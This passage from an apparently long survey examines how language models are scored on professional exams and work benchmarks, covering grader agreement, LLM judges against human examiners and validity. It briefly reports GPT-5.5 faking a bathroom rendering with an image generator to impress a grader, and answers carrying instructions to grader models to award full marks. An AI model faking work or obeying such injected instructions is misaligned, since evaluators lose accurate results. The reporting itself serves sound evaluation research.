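Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the answers are good, as they now often are. Suppose two examiners each pass 95 of 100 answers and never fail the same one. They agree on 90% of the answers, all of them passes, but disagree about every answer that either one failed. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

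For grades on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily. In the quadratic version, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. The three lawyers in LEXam had an average quadratic kappa of 0.49, which Fan and colleagues call substantial agreement, though a common convention labels values between 0.41 and 0.60 as moderate. Their grades had a higher correlation, 0.70. Correlation doesn't fall when one grader is consistently stricter than another, so the lawyers probably agreed more on which answers were better than on how many points they deserved.

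Even when a task is broken into yes-or-no criteria, experts can accept a criterion as fair and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. For PRBench, two experts checked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 questions against the rubrics, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.589. In a separate check, experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate and relevant.

ProfBench reports far better agreement. When graders with the same professional background rechecked 1,127 decisions, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.912. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automatically written rubrics, found much less agreement when non-experts rechecked 367 criteria. They agreed with ProfBench's experts on 64.0%, but chance alone would have produced about 50%, so kappa was only 0.281. The non-experts may have lacked the necessary knowledge. Some criteria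 may also be unclear, since *Rubricon* excluded ProfBench's chemistry tasks for vague criteria and inconsistent rules about numerical precision.

### Exams and professional tasks

Two of the four main datasets with graded explanations or essays use real exams. The other two apply a rubric borrowed from exams to questions from professional work.

| Dataset | Material | Size | Standard for grading | Best result reported |
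|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainCPE (2023) | Chinese licensing exam for pharmacists | 189 official test questions, over 7,000 others | Official explanations | GPT-4: 75.7% of answers correct |
| LEXam (2025) | Law exams at the University of Zurich | 2,841 open questions, 4,696 multiple-choice | Professors' solutions | GPT-5: 70.2 out of 100 on open questions |
| ProfBench (2025) | Reports on physics, chemistry, finance and consulting | 80 tasks, about 2,450 criteria | Rubrics by professionals | GPT-5: 65.9% |
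| PRBench (2025) | Requests for advice in finance and law | 1,100 tasks, 19,356 criteria | Rubrics by professionals | 0.51 in finance, 0.50 in law |

LEXam's questions come from 340 university exams that students sat between 2016 and 2023. Passing these exams does not license anyone to practise law. The university had put them on its public website, so models may have trained on them. In one question, three parties agree to settle disputes "either by arbitration in Switzerland or by French courts", and the candidate must decide whether a Swiss statute governs the validity of that clause. A model applied the wrong article of the statute, overlooked that both parties to the dispute live in Switzerland, and scored 0.2 out of 1.

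Fan and colleagues had three language models grade every answer and counted only the lowest of the three grades, which gave GPT-5 a score of 70.2. The graders' individual averages for GPT-5 were between 76 and 78. The rule is meant to stop a model from favouring its own answers or those of related models, but it also lowers every model's score by several points.

For ProfBench, 38 professionals wrote tasks that they might give to a junior colleague, spending 10 to 20 hours on each. One task is to write an investment memo on how an international vaccine fund raised money on capital markets. The professionals were not allowed to use language models at any stage. Wang and colleagues justify this rule by citing an earlier benchmark, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers and then scored over 97%, far ahead of the other models.

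Criteria written by people can still be poor. One criterion for the vaccine memo requires it to state that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments, which a sound memo on bond markets could leave out. Longer answers are more likely to include such points by chance, and ProfBench weights its criteria from 1 to 4, with no deductions. However, the effect of length seems small. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write more, its answers grew by about a third and its score rose by 1.1 points. A setting that shortened its answers by almost a third lowered its score by 3.0 points.

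PRBench has the most criteria of the four. Its 182 contributors drew on questions from their own work and their clients, and Akyürek and colleagues discouraged exam-like questions. They also report results on "hard" subsets, which contain the half of the questions on which the tested models did worst. The best scores on these subsets were 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law, but they are low partly because of how the questions were selected, as in FinExam-10K.

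ProfBench and PRBench have no pass mark. GPT-5's score of 65.9% means its reports met about two thirds of the criteria, weighted by importance. An employer might find such a report excellent or useless, depending on which criteria it missed.

The three datasets from 2025 all rely on LLM judges for their main results because human grading takes too long. The lawyers in LEXam needed about ten hours to grade 50 answers. At that speed, one lawyer would need more than 500 hours to grade one model's answers to the 2,541 open questions in the test set.

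## Do automatic graders agree with human examiners?

Researchers test whether an LLM judge can replace an examiner by having people and the judge grade the same answers. The results range from close agreement to a gap of 77 points out of 100.

The judge usually receives the question, any vignette, the rubric, the maximum score, a reference answer and the answer to grade. It returns a score, sometimes with reasons. For the tenancy question in the previous section, it might return "yes" or "no" for each of the five criteria and quote the sentence that earned each point. If it returns only a score, such as "7", the researcher can't see where it went wrong.

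### GPT-4.1 against a certified grader on the CFA exam

In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) had 23 models answer 43 essay questions, worth 149 points, from a mock CFA Level III exam. A certified grader and GPT-4.1 each graded all 989 answers. GPT-4.1 received the question, the vignette, the point scheme and the reference answer, and had to return a single whole-number score.

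The two gave the same grade to 70.4% of the answers. On a scale of 100, the human gave 5.6 points more on average, although the rows for the individual models average only 5.2. The gap varied widely between models:

| Model | Human grade | GPT-4.1's grade | Difference | Rank by human | Rank by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 75.2 | +8.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 81.9 | 76.5 | +5.4 | 2 | 3 |
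| o4-mini | 79.9 | 83.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5 | 81.2 | −2.7 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.9 | 67.8 | +10.1 | 5 (tied) | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.5 | 54.4 | +14.1 | 12 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.4 | 63.1 | −0.7 | 17 | 11 |

The human grader and GPT-4.1 rank the same four models highest, and their rankings of all 23 models have a correlation of about 0.9. So GPT-4.1's grades can separate strong models from weak ones, but they cannot settle which of the top four is best. If the essays alone decided the result and the pass mark were 65%, 15 models would pass with the human grader but only 10 with GPT-4.1.

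The 70.4% agreement is hard to judge because only one human graded the answers. A second certified grader might have matched the first on 90% of the answers or on 65%. At 65%, GPT-4.1 would be as good a substitute for the first grader as another person. That figure is plausible, since the three lawyers who graded answers for LEXam differed by almost two points out of ten on average.

Both graders' scores are probably higher than the models would earn in a real exam. Each model wrote three answers to every question and submitted the one it rated highest. The self-rating prompt that Shetty and colleagues print includes the reference answer, which candidates in a real exam don't have.

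### GPT-4o against the official committee in Poland

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must pass an exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on the 2025 exam. Under the same time limits as the human candidates, the models took the first two parts, a test of 50 multiple-choice questions and a written judgment, but not the third, an interview.

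For the multiple-choice test, the team built a system that searched statutes, commentary and past rulings. They chose it because it had done best on 249 questions from five earlier exams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Closed-book, earlier exams | Closed-book, 2025 | With search, earlier exams | With search, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.9 | 72.0 | 88.4 | 74.0 |
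| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.5 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 40.0 |
| Bielik | 65.9 | 64.0 | 77.4 | 70.0 |

Claude's 40% is misleading because request limits let it answer only 30 of the 50 questions before time ran out, and it got 20 of those right. The closed-book scores fell by two to six points in 2025, but a drop that small on 50 questions could be due to chance, so it gives no sign that the models had memorised the earlier exams. GPT-4.1's score with search fell by 14 points. The committee told the team that the exams differed in difficulty, but the search system had also been tuned on the earlier questions. With a simpler search, tried after the exam, GPT-4.1 scored 84%.

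In the written part, the candidate reads a case and drafts the Chamber's judgment. To pass, the candidate needs at least 50 of 100 points and no "cardinal" errors, which are so basic that they mean failure whatever the total. The official committee failed all three models. Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o grade the same judgments using the committee's criteria and a solution set out in 12 points. Each cell below gives the committee's points first and GPT-4o's second.

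| Criterion | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment | 20 | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Flow of logic | 10 | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language | 10 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The disagreement is clearest on the criterion for legal provisions, where the committee gave all three judgments 0 points out of 30 and GPT-4o gave all three 28. This criterion and the analysis of the facts account for 50 of the 51 points between the two graders' totals for GPT-4.1's judgment. The graders nearly agreed on the language of the judgments by the two larger models.

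GPT-4o penalized one central error only lightly and missed others. The case turned on a bidder's incomplete document. Under Article 107(2) of the procurement law, the public body should have asked the bidder to complete it, but Bielik relied on Article 107(3), which forbids such additions. GPT-4o labeled this a "minor discrepancy" and deducted two points. It also described Claude's provisions as "correctly referenced", although the committee found that Claude had cited articles that do not exist. All three judgments had three members deciding a case that called for one. GPT-4o did not raise this in its comments, even though the solution in its prompt covered the point.

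This is a small experiment, with three texts about a single case. The committee knew that models had written them, which may have made it harsher, and its zero for legal provisions on every text is severe. Karp and colleagues report only the committee's joint marks, so we can't tell how much its members disagreed. The committee and GPT-4o may also have applied different fourth criteria, because GPT-4o was prompted to grade the wording of the ruling rather than the logic of the reasoning. But bias in the committee could hardly justify 85 points for Bielik, whose judgment was dated before the appeal and had no proper header. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about automatic graders in late 2026.

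### Why one judge was strict and the other lenient

The wording of the prompts does not fully explain why one model graded more harshly than the human examiner and the other more generously, because both prompts asked for strict grading. Shetty and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to be a "strict" grader, to follow the grading details exactly and to give no credit for answers that were only close. They suspect that this made it harsher than the human. But Karp and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade with the critical eye of a senior judge, and it was still far too generous.

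The rubrics differ more. A CFA question is worth three or four points on average, and the point scheme specifies what earns each point. GPT-4o had to choose a number from 0 to 30 for the "correct selection and interpretation" of the law. The solution it graded against listed 12 findings without assigning points to them, and the prompt did not mention cardinal errors. A grader can therefore notice that a judgment rests on the wrong article and still have no reason to deduct 25 points rather than two.

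Longer answers may have lost points in some cases and gained them in others. Shetty and colleagues note that the reference answers were shorter than the models' answers, which may have lowered the models' scores. In Poland, Claude's judgment ran to more than 3,500 words and got GPT-4o's highest mark, but by only two points. GPT-4o's feedback also described parts of Bielik's judgment as verbose, while the committee found the text so short that it was incomprehensible.

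Polish procurement law is also more specialised than portfolio management, and GPT-4o had no statutes to check suspicious citations against. The human graders may also explain part of the contrast, since one CFA grader may be lenient and an official committee strict. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to change one at a time, for example by giving GPT-4o the same judgments with points attached to each of the 12 findings.

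### The written part of the Brazilian bar exam

OAB-Bench uses a more detailed point scheme. The benchmark's 105 questions come from the written part of three editions of the Brazilian bar exam held in 2024 (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025, *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*). A candidate drafts a legal document worth 5 points, answers four questions worth 1.25 points each, and needs 6 points out of 10 to pass. The official table splits each answer into small parts, such as 0.35 points for an argument and 0.10 for the article that supports it, and the judge must give each part full points or none.

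To test the judges, Pires and colleagues transcribed three handwritten scripts that successful candidates had shared online with their official marks.

| Script | Official mark | o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 | 10.35 | 9.40 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 | 7.75 | 7.45 |
| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 | 7.35 | 7.79 |

GPT-4o's total was 10.35 out of 10 because it gave 2 points for a question worth 1.25. It was supposed to grade only the second half at that point, but it graded both halves together. It also added up the parts of the legal document incorrectly, which lowered the candidate's mark by 0.2 points. OpenAI's o1 made no such mistakes, and its total for labour law matches the official mark exactly. The match is partly luck, because o1 gave 0.6 points too few on one question and 0.6 too many on the other parts.

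All three scripts had passed, so the test cannot show whether the judges would fail a bad one. They might not, since all three added at least 1.35 points to the civil law script, which had barely passed with 6.10. With the same increase, a script that deserved 5 would also have passed. Pires and colleagues nevertheless used o1 to grade four models, for $50 to $55 per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 7.93 and passed all 21 exams, but its lowest mark was 6.50. If o1 overmarked that exam by as much as it did the civil law script, Claude should have failed it.

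### Newer judges

More recent judges agree more closely with human examiners, at least with a good rubric. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of automatic grading of legal answers, describes several tests. In one, Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four final exams at American law schools. With the professor's rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 for a bare prompt. When they reviewed the largest disagreements, they found mistakes by the professor as well as by GPT-5.

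Al Zubaer and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a grader of German law exams. When it had neither a sample solution nor a grading scheme, its agreement with the human graders (weighted kappa) was 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law. When it had both, agreement rose to 0.60 and 0.91. The public law figure equals the agreement between the human graders, but it is based on only 16 scripts. The same additions lowered agreement for GPT-5.1, a later model, so a prompt that works for one model needs to be tested again on the next.

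Drozdov and colleagues report that on yes-or-no criteria for legal research, LLM judges agreed with lawyers at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the lawyers agreed with each other at 0.64. Nagl points out that the comparison is unequal. The LLM judges were compared with the majority vote of three lawyers, which usually cancels out one lawyer's mistake, while the lawyers were compared with one another.

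JudgmentBench found weaker agreement. It prompted a model to write answers at three levels of quality, so the intended order was known. Practising lawyers compared the answers in pairs, and the resulting order correlated with the intended one at 0.91. GPT-5.4's comparisons correlated with the lawyers' orderings at only 0.38, and its rubric scores at only 0.20. The lawyers' own rubric scores correlated with the intended order at only 0.15, so the rubrics probably measured something other than the intended quality.

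Many of these figures are correlations, which would not change if a judge gave every script three points too many. As Nagl notes, such a judge would rank the candidates correctly, but it could pass many who should fail.

### Why two agreeing judges can both be wrong

Some benchmarks check an LLM judge only against other LLM judges. For Magis-Bench, which is based on exams for Brazilian magistrates, the judges' agreement was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Nagl lists no comparison with human graders. The same caution applies to JFinBench, where models from OpenAI and Anthropic grade the written answers.

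Suppose two LLM judges each make the right pass-or-fail decision on 80% of the answers. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 94% of those shared decisions are right. If they make the same errors, they agree on every answer, but only 80% of the shared decisions are right. Judges that agree more often can therefore be less reliable when they agree. Shared errors are likely because the judges are trained on similar data and given the same reference answer. If that answer contains a mistake, they may all repeat it.

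In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges graded, on a scale from 0 to 10, the same 15 essay answers to Thai bar exam questions. They all received the question, the official grading regulation, the reference answer and the candidate's answer. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three LLM judges chosen in advance (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro).

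Three answers caused most of the difference. Each reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law, and the regulation does not specify how to grade that. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points because of the omission, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges, which is practically the same.

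On the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 judges averaged 5 points or more, including GPT-5.5 Pro with 7.3 and Claude 4.7 Opus with 6.8. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with 2.3, and its scores were inconsistent. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that no judge reproduced the strict minority view, although both views fit the regulation. A researcher who saw only the judges' scores would think these answers were easy to grade. If the bar examiners adopted the strict view, nearly all the judges' scores would be too high.

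The alphas are imprecise because they come from only 15 answers. The 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The judges' agreement also depended partly on the shared reference answer, since their alpha fell to 0.47 without it.

### Biases of LLM judges

LLM judges tend to favour long answers, although length made little difference in ProfBench. When comparing two answers, a judge may also favour one because of its position. Researchers can run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the preference changes.

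A model used as a grader may favor answers written in its own style, but Shetty and colleagues' data show no sign of this. GPT-4.1 scored its own answers 14.1 points lower than the human did, the largest gap for any model. This does not prove that GPT-4.1 grades itself especially harshly. The gap's standard error, estimated from the variation between questions, is nearly 6 points, and a few of the 23 models would be that far from the average by chance. The human's scores for the other five OpenAI models were on average only 2.7 points higher than GPT-4.1's, compared with 5.4 points higher for other companies' models, but this difference may also be due to chance.

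Manipulated answers and updates to the grader are larger weaknesses. An answer can contain an instruction to the grader, such as to award full marks. According to Nagl, such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average against graders that use rubrics. This matters little when models sit an ordinary exam, but a great deal if students or developers know that a model will do the grading. Updates can also change how strictly a grader marks, in one case by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000, so scores from before and after an update may not be comparable.

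Some judges use only a few of the available scores. In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every one of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks whenever the conclusion was right, even where it described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its comments. Random variation between runs accounts for less of the disagreement. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues repeated the grading three times at temperature zero, Claude 4.6 Opus gave identical scores, and GPT-5.4 Pro's scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.39 points.

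### Improving and checking a judge

Using several judges from different companies reduces errors that only one of them makes, but the Thai study shows that it doesn't reduce errors they share.

Grading one criterion at a time makes it easier to find mistakes. Nagl reports that automatic graders and people agree better on yes-or-no decisions than on finer scales, though partly because coarse grades hide small differences. But in the study by Cope and colleagues, scoring each rubric element separately came no closer to the professor's grades than giving a single score. A program should add up the points, since GPT-4o could not do so reliably.

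Researchers can test the judge on answers whose scores are known before using it to grade real ones. A blank page and a copy of the question should get almost nothing, and the official solution should get nearly full marks. Altered copies of a good answer reveal more. In the Polish case, one could take a correct judgment, replace Article 107(2) with 107(3) throughout, change the conclusion to match and see how many points it loses. A loss of only two points would mean that the judge is not ready to grade real answers.

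The most important check is to have experts grade a random sample of the real answers. They should not see the judge's grades beforehand, because people tend to move towards a grade they have seen. At least two experts should grade each answer, so the researcher can compare the judge's disagreement with the experts to the experts' disagreement with each other. Nagl recommends repeating the check whenever the judge changes. This can take a lot of work. In one calculus exam, people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined human and automatic grades were as accurate as human grading alone.

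### Correcting for the judge's errors

A sample graded by experts can also be used to correct the judge's results. Suppose each answer either meets a criterion or does not. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of good answers that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If *t* is the true share of good answers, the judge accepts

observed rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

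The first part is the good answers it rightly accepts, and the second is the bad ones it lets through. Solving for *t* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, if a judge accepts 78% of a model's answers, and the experts' sample shows a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the true rate is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.48 ÷ 0.6 = 0.80. The correction is only two points because the judge's errors nearly cancel out. Out of 100 answers, it wrongly rejects 8 and wrongly accepts 6. Those 14 errors would matter a great deal if the judge were grading human candidates.

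The corrected figure has a wide margin of error. If the judge graded 500 answers and the experts' sample contained 50 good and 50 bad ones, the standard error would be about 7 points and the 95% interval would run from 67% to 93%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of sensitivity. The formula can also give impossible results. With the same sensitivity and specificity, an observed rate of 95% would correspond to a true rate of 108%, a sign that at least one of the two estimates is wrong for these answers. The formula also assumes that the experts are always right, which cannot have been true of all the Thai examiners.

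A correction measured on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's. In the CFA study, the gap between the human and GPT-4.1 scores ranged from −3.3 to +14.1 points across models. Adding the average gap to every score would not change GPT-4.1's ranking of the models. In the example above, suppose the judge also accepts 78% of a second model's answers, but with a sensitivity of only 0.85. The second model's true rate is then 87%, seven points higher than the first model's. To compare models, experts therefore need to check a sample of answers from each one.

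## Does an exam score mean the same for a model as for a person?

A newly trained pharmacist who scores 85% on a pharmacy exam can probably also read a doctor's handwriting, notice that a customer is confused and phone the doctor about an odd dose, although the exam tested none of this. It is much less clear what else a model with the same score can do, even if it has never seen the questions and every answer was graded correctly.

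### What test designers mean by validity

Test designers call an interpretation of a score *valid* if evidence supports it. A score may be good evidence that someone knows pharmacology but poor evidence that they could run a pharmacy. Kane divides such an interpretation into four steps, which García-Hidalgo and colleagues apply to language models. *Scoring* turns the answers into a number. *Generalisation* uses that number to predict performance on similar questions, *extrapolation* uses exam performance to predict performance on the job, and *decision* uses that prediction to justify an action, such as granting a licence. Wrong answer keys undermine scoring, and leaked questions undermine generalisation. Extrapolation is the hardest step to check because it concerns abilities that the exam does not test.

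When testing people, examiners can rely on abilities usually going together. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* gives the usual argument for multiple-choice questions in medical licensing, which is that no exam can cover every clinical situation, but people who have retained the knowledge can generally apply it. There is some evidence for this link, as *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?* notes that passing a licensing exam is associated with better patient outcomes. Machines often have one ability without the others that would usually accompany it in a person. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies better than any accountant but cannot audit a company.

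An exam can mislead if it covers too little of the competence it is meant to test (*construct underrepresentation*) or if it rewards something else (*construct-irrelevant variance*). The four Spanish exams described below have a little of the second problem. Someone who knew no medicine and always picked the longest option would score 34.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Comparing two groups by their scores also requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that the items measure the same thing in both. For example, a word problem about train times tests arithmetic in native speakers, but it partly tests English in people still learning the language. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests made for humans, explains that if a test works differently in two groups, either the test is flawed or the groups differ in what it is supposed to measure. A formal check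 needs answers from many individuals in each group. A simpler check, possible with published totals, is whether the same items are hard for both groups.

### Item facility and the ceiling

Here are three invented items with their facilities, the shares of human candidates and of 12 models that answer them correctly:

| Item | Human facility | Machine facility |
|---|---|---|
| Which vitamin do patients with scurvy lack? | 95% | 100% (12 of 12) |
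| Four patients call at once. Which one should the nurse see first? | 70% | 58% (7 of 12) |
| On which chromosome is the gene for Wilson's disease? | 30% | 100% (12 of 12) |

Few people remember the chromosome, but any model that has learned the contents of a genetics textbook can name it. A *rank correlation* measures how similar the order of difficulty is for two groups, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For these three items it is exactly 0.

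If all 12 models had also answered the nursing item correctly, all three machine facilities would be 100% and the correlation would be undefined. This is a *ceiling effect*, in which items that every model gets right are tied, hiding any differences in how hard the models found them. The more items reach the ceiling, the lower the correlation tends to be, even if people and models find the same things hard.

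### Four Spanish health exams

Spain selects applicants for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy with four exams of the same format. Each has about 200 items with four options, and a wrong answer deducts a third of the points a right one earns. García-Hidalgo and colleagues used the January 2026 editions, which have 839 valid items in total. They ran 12 configurations once each: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with a neutral and an "expert" prompt.

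GPT-5.2 with high effort and the neutral prompt scored highest, at 94.8%, and Claude Haiku with the neutral prompt scored lowest, at 85.2%. The facilities and correlations in the table use the 828 items with complete data for both candidates and models.

| Exam | Valid items | Score of GPT-5.2 (high, neutral) | Mean human facility | Mean machine facility | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
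| Medicine | 203 | 99.5% | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 220 | 90.5% | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 210 | 92.4% | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 97.1% | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| All | 839 | 94.8% | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

Items that people find hard tend to be harder for models too, but the overall correlation is moderate, at 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45). The average machine facility was 72% on the tenth of items that candidates found hardest and 100% on the easiest tenth. Human difficulty leaves most of the variation in machine facility between items unexplained.

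A ceiling effect is an obvious possible explanation, since all 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 items correctly. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated the effect of the ceiling alone. They assumed that the items' relative difficulty is the same for models and people, and that models are better by a fixed amount, chosen to match the average machine facility. In 2,000 simulated exams, the correlation averaged 0.63, with 95% of values between 0.59 and 0.66 and none as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 items that all 12 configurations but fewer than half of the candidates would answer correctly, compared with 147 in the actual results.

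So the models were not only stronger than the candidates but also had different strengths and weaknesses. The gap between 0.40 and 0.63 may still exaggerate the difference, for two reasons. First, the study puts the standard error of an item's machine facility at up to about 15 points, roughly what 12 independent models would give, but the panel has only four models, and a model given a new prompt will often repeat its mistakes. If the simulation also treated the 12 configurations as independent, its prediction is too high. Second, 24 of the nursing and pharmacy items came with an image that only the candidates could see, which made those items harder for the models alone. The psychology exam, which had no images and the lowest machine facility, produced the highest correlation, although the differences between the exams may be due to chance.

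The models' mistakes were fairly similar to the candidates'. In 63.7% of 672 errors, the models chose the wrong option that was most popular among candidates. That is close to the 64.9% expected if they had spread their errors over the wrong options in the same proportions as the candidates, and well above the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. This doesn't show that models and people share the same misconceptions, because a plausible distractor may attract each for different reasons. The models also did much better than candidates on the items where candidates chose one particular wrong option more often than the right one. On average, candidates answered these items correctly 24.4% of the time and the models 79.5%.

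The image results are hard to interpret. In medicine, where the researchers supplied the images, the models correctly answered 89.9% of the image items and 96.6% of the others. In nursing and pharmacy, where the researchers withheld the images, the figures were 71.2% and 95.1%. The larger gap suggests that the images helped, but the exams and questions also differ. Even without the images, the models answered 71.2% of the image items correctly, much as GPT-5 did on the journal questions in the Microsoft study.

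García-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that a high score should not count as the same evidence of competence for a model as for a person. They did not measure clinical work, and they could not formally test measurement invariance because they had only total scores for the human candidates.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a study in Chinese, comes closer to testing extrapolation. It tested ten models on 1,536 items written by physicians. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of treatment guidelines, but between 0.292 and 0.658 on standardised patient cases and between 0.182 and 0.447 on cases from real laboratory practice. In the real cases, they averaged 0.770 for picking out the relevant clinical information, but only 0.165 for matching it with the right evidence and 0.160 for making recommendations. Such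 low case scores would be surprising in a doctor who knew the guidelines almost perfectly, although the abstract reports no scores by doctors on the same cases.

### Exam scores and results at work

Several benchmarks now use whole pieces of work instead of questions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 finished projects, bought mostly from freelancers. Each consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. In one, the client wants a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. People compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the system's work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the system's work is at least as good as the professional's.

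The best agent (a model that can use software and act over many steps) reached 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Better tools explain part of this rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By the time Fable 5 was tested, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts. But models tested under these conditions still differed widely. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, well under half of Fable 5's result, though Fable 5 also had a larger budget.

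*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers more occupations, using projects that experts had already completed in 55 fields from finance to brain imaging. A program checks the result, and the agent passes only if it earns full credit. In June 2026 the best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the 38 hardest. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists newer results on a revised set of 122 tasks, where Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%.

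These percentages are far below the exam scores of the same models. Fable 5 averaged 95.8% on the Japanese finance exams without tools. But the two kinds of test differ in much more than the skill they require:

| | Multiple-choice exam | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a person needs | Minutes per item | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 | Hours to weeks |
| Material | The item, sometimes with a case or image | A brief and input files | A task description and input files |
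| Tools | None if closed-book | A computer with professional software and web access | A computer with the software for the task |
| Result | One letter | Finished files, such as a video or floor plan | Finished files, such as a financial model |
| Success | Enough points in total | A reasonable client would accept the work | Every check passed |

Different standards of success alone account for a good part of the gap. Suppose a project requires 20 decisions, each as hard as an item on the Spanish exams, and a single mistake makes the whole project fail. A model that gets 94.8% of such decisions right would complete only 34% of the projects, if its errors are independent. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* raises the same problem for medicine, where accuracy per question can overstate how well a model handles a whole case. If Agents' Last Exam gave partial credit,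 as most exams do, Gemini 4 Carbon would score 77.4%, enough to pass many professional exams.

The type of work tested affects the results just as much. GPT-5.2, which had the best score on the Spanish exams, scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, experts judged its work at least as good as a professional's in 71% of cases. GDPval tasks take a person about seven hours and mostly involve research and writing. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video and other visual work, which finance and medical exams aren't meant to test. It is fairer to compare exam scores with work in the same profession. The best results on Snorkel AI's leaderboards are 25.1% on financial workflows, 46.0% on legal ones and 15.8% on building financial models in spreadsheets. So the gap remains in fields where models pass the exams easily, though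 strict success criteria probably explain some of it here too.

As with exam items, the tasks that take people longest are not the ones that models fail. On the Remote Labor Index, models' success rate does not fall as the time a professional needed for the project rises. Current models finish some digital art and programming work in minutes when a person would need hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

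Work tasks also expose faults that an exam cannot. One project required realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to fake the picture that should have come from it. The result would have impressed a grader who looked only at the picture.

### Do better exam scores predict better work?

A researcher could answer this by testing many models on an exam and on work from the same profession, then correlating the results. Such studies are hard to find. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, gives points to developers who examine whether scores correlate with clinical performance, and awards full marks even for preliminary evidence. The Chinese study tested the same ten models on knowledge and on cases, and their ranking changed from one to the other. All ten scored within 2.2 points of each other on knowledge,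 so those scores could hardly have predicted the results on cases.

Four models from the Japanese finance exams also have results on work benchmarks:

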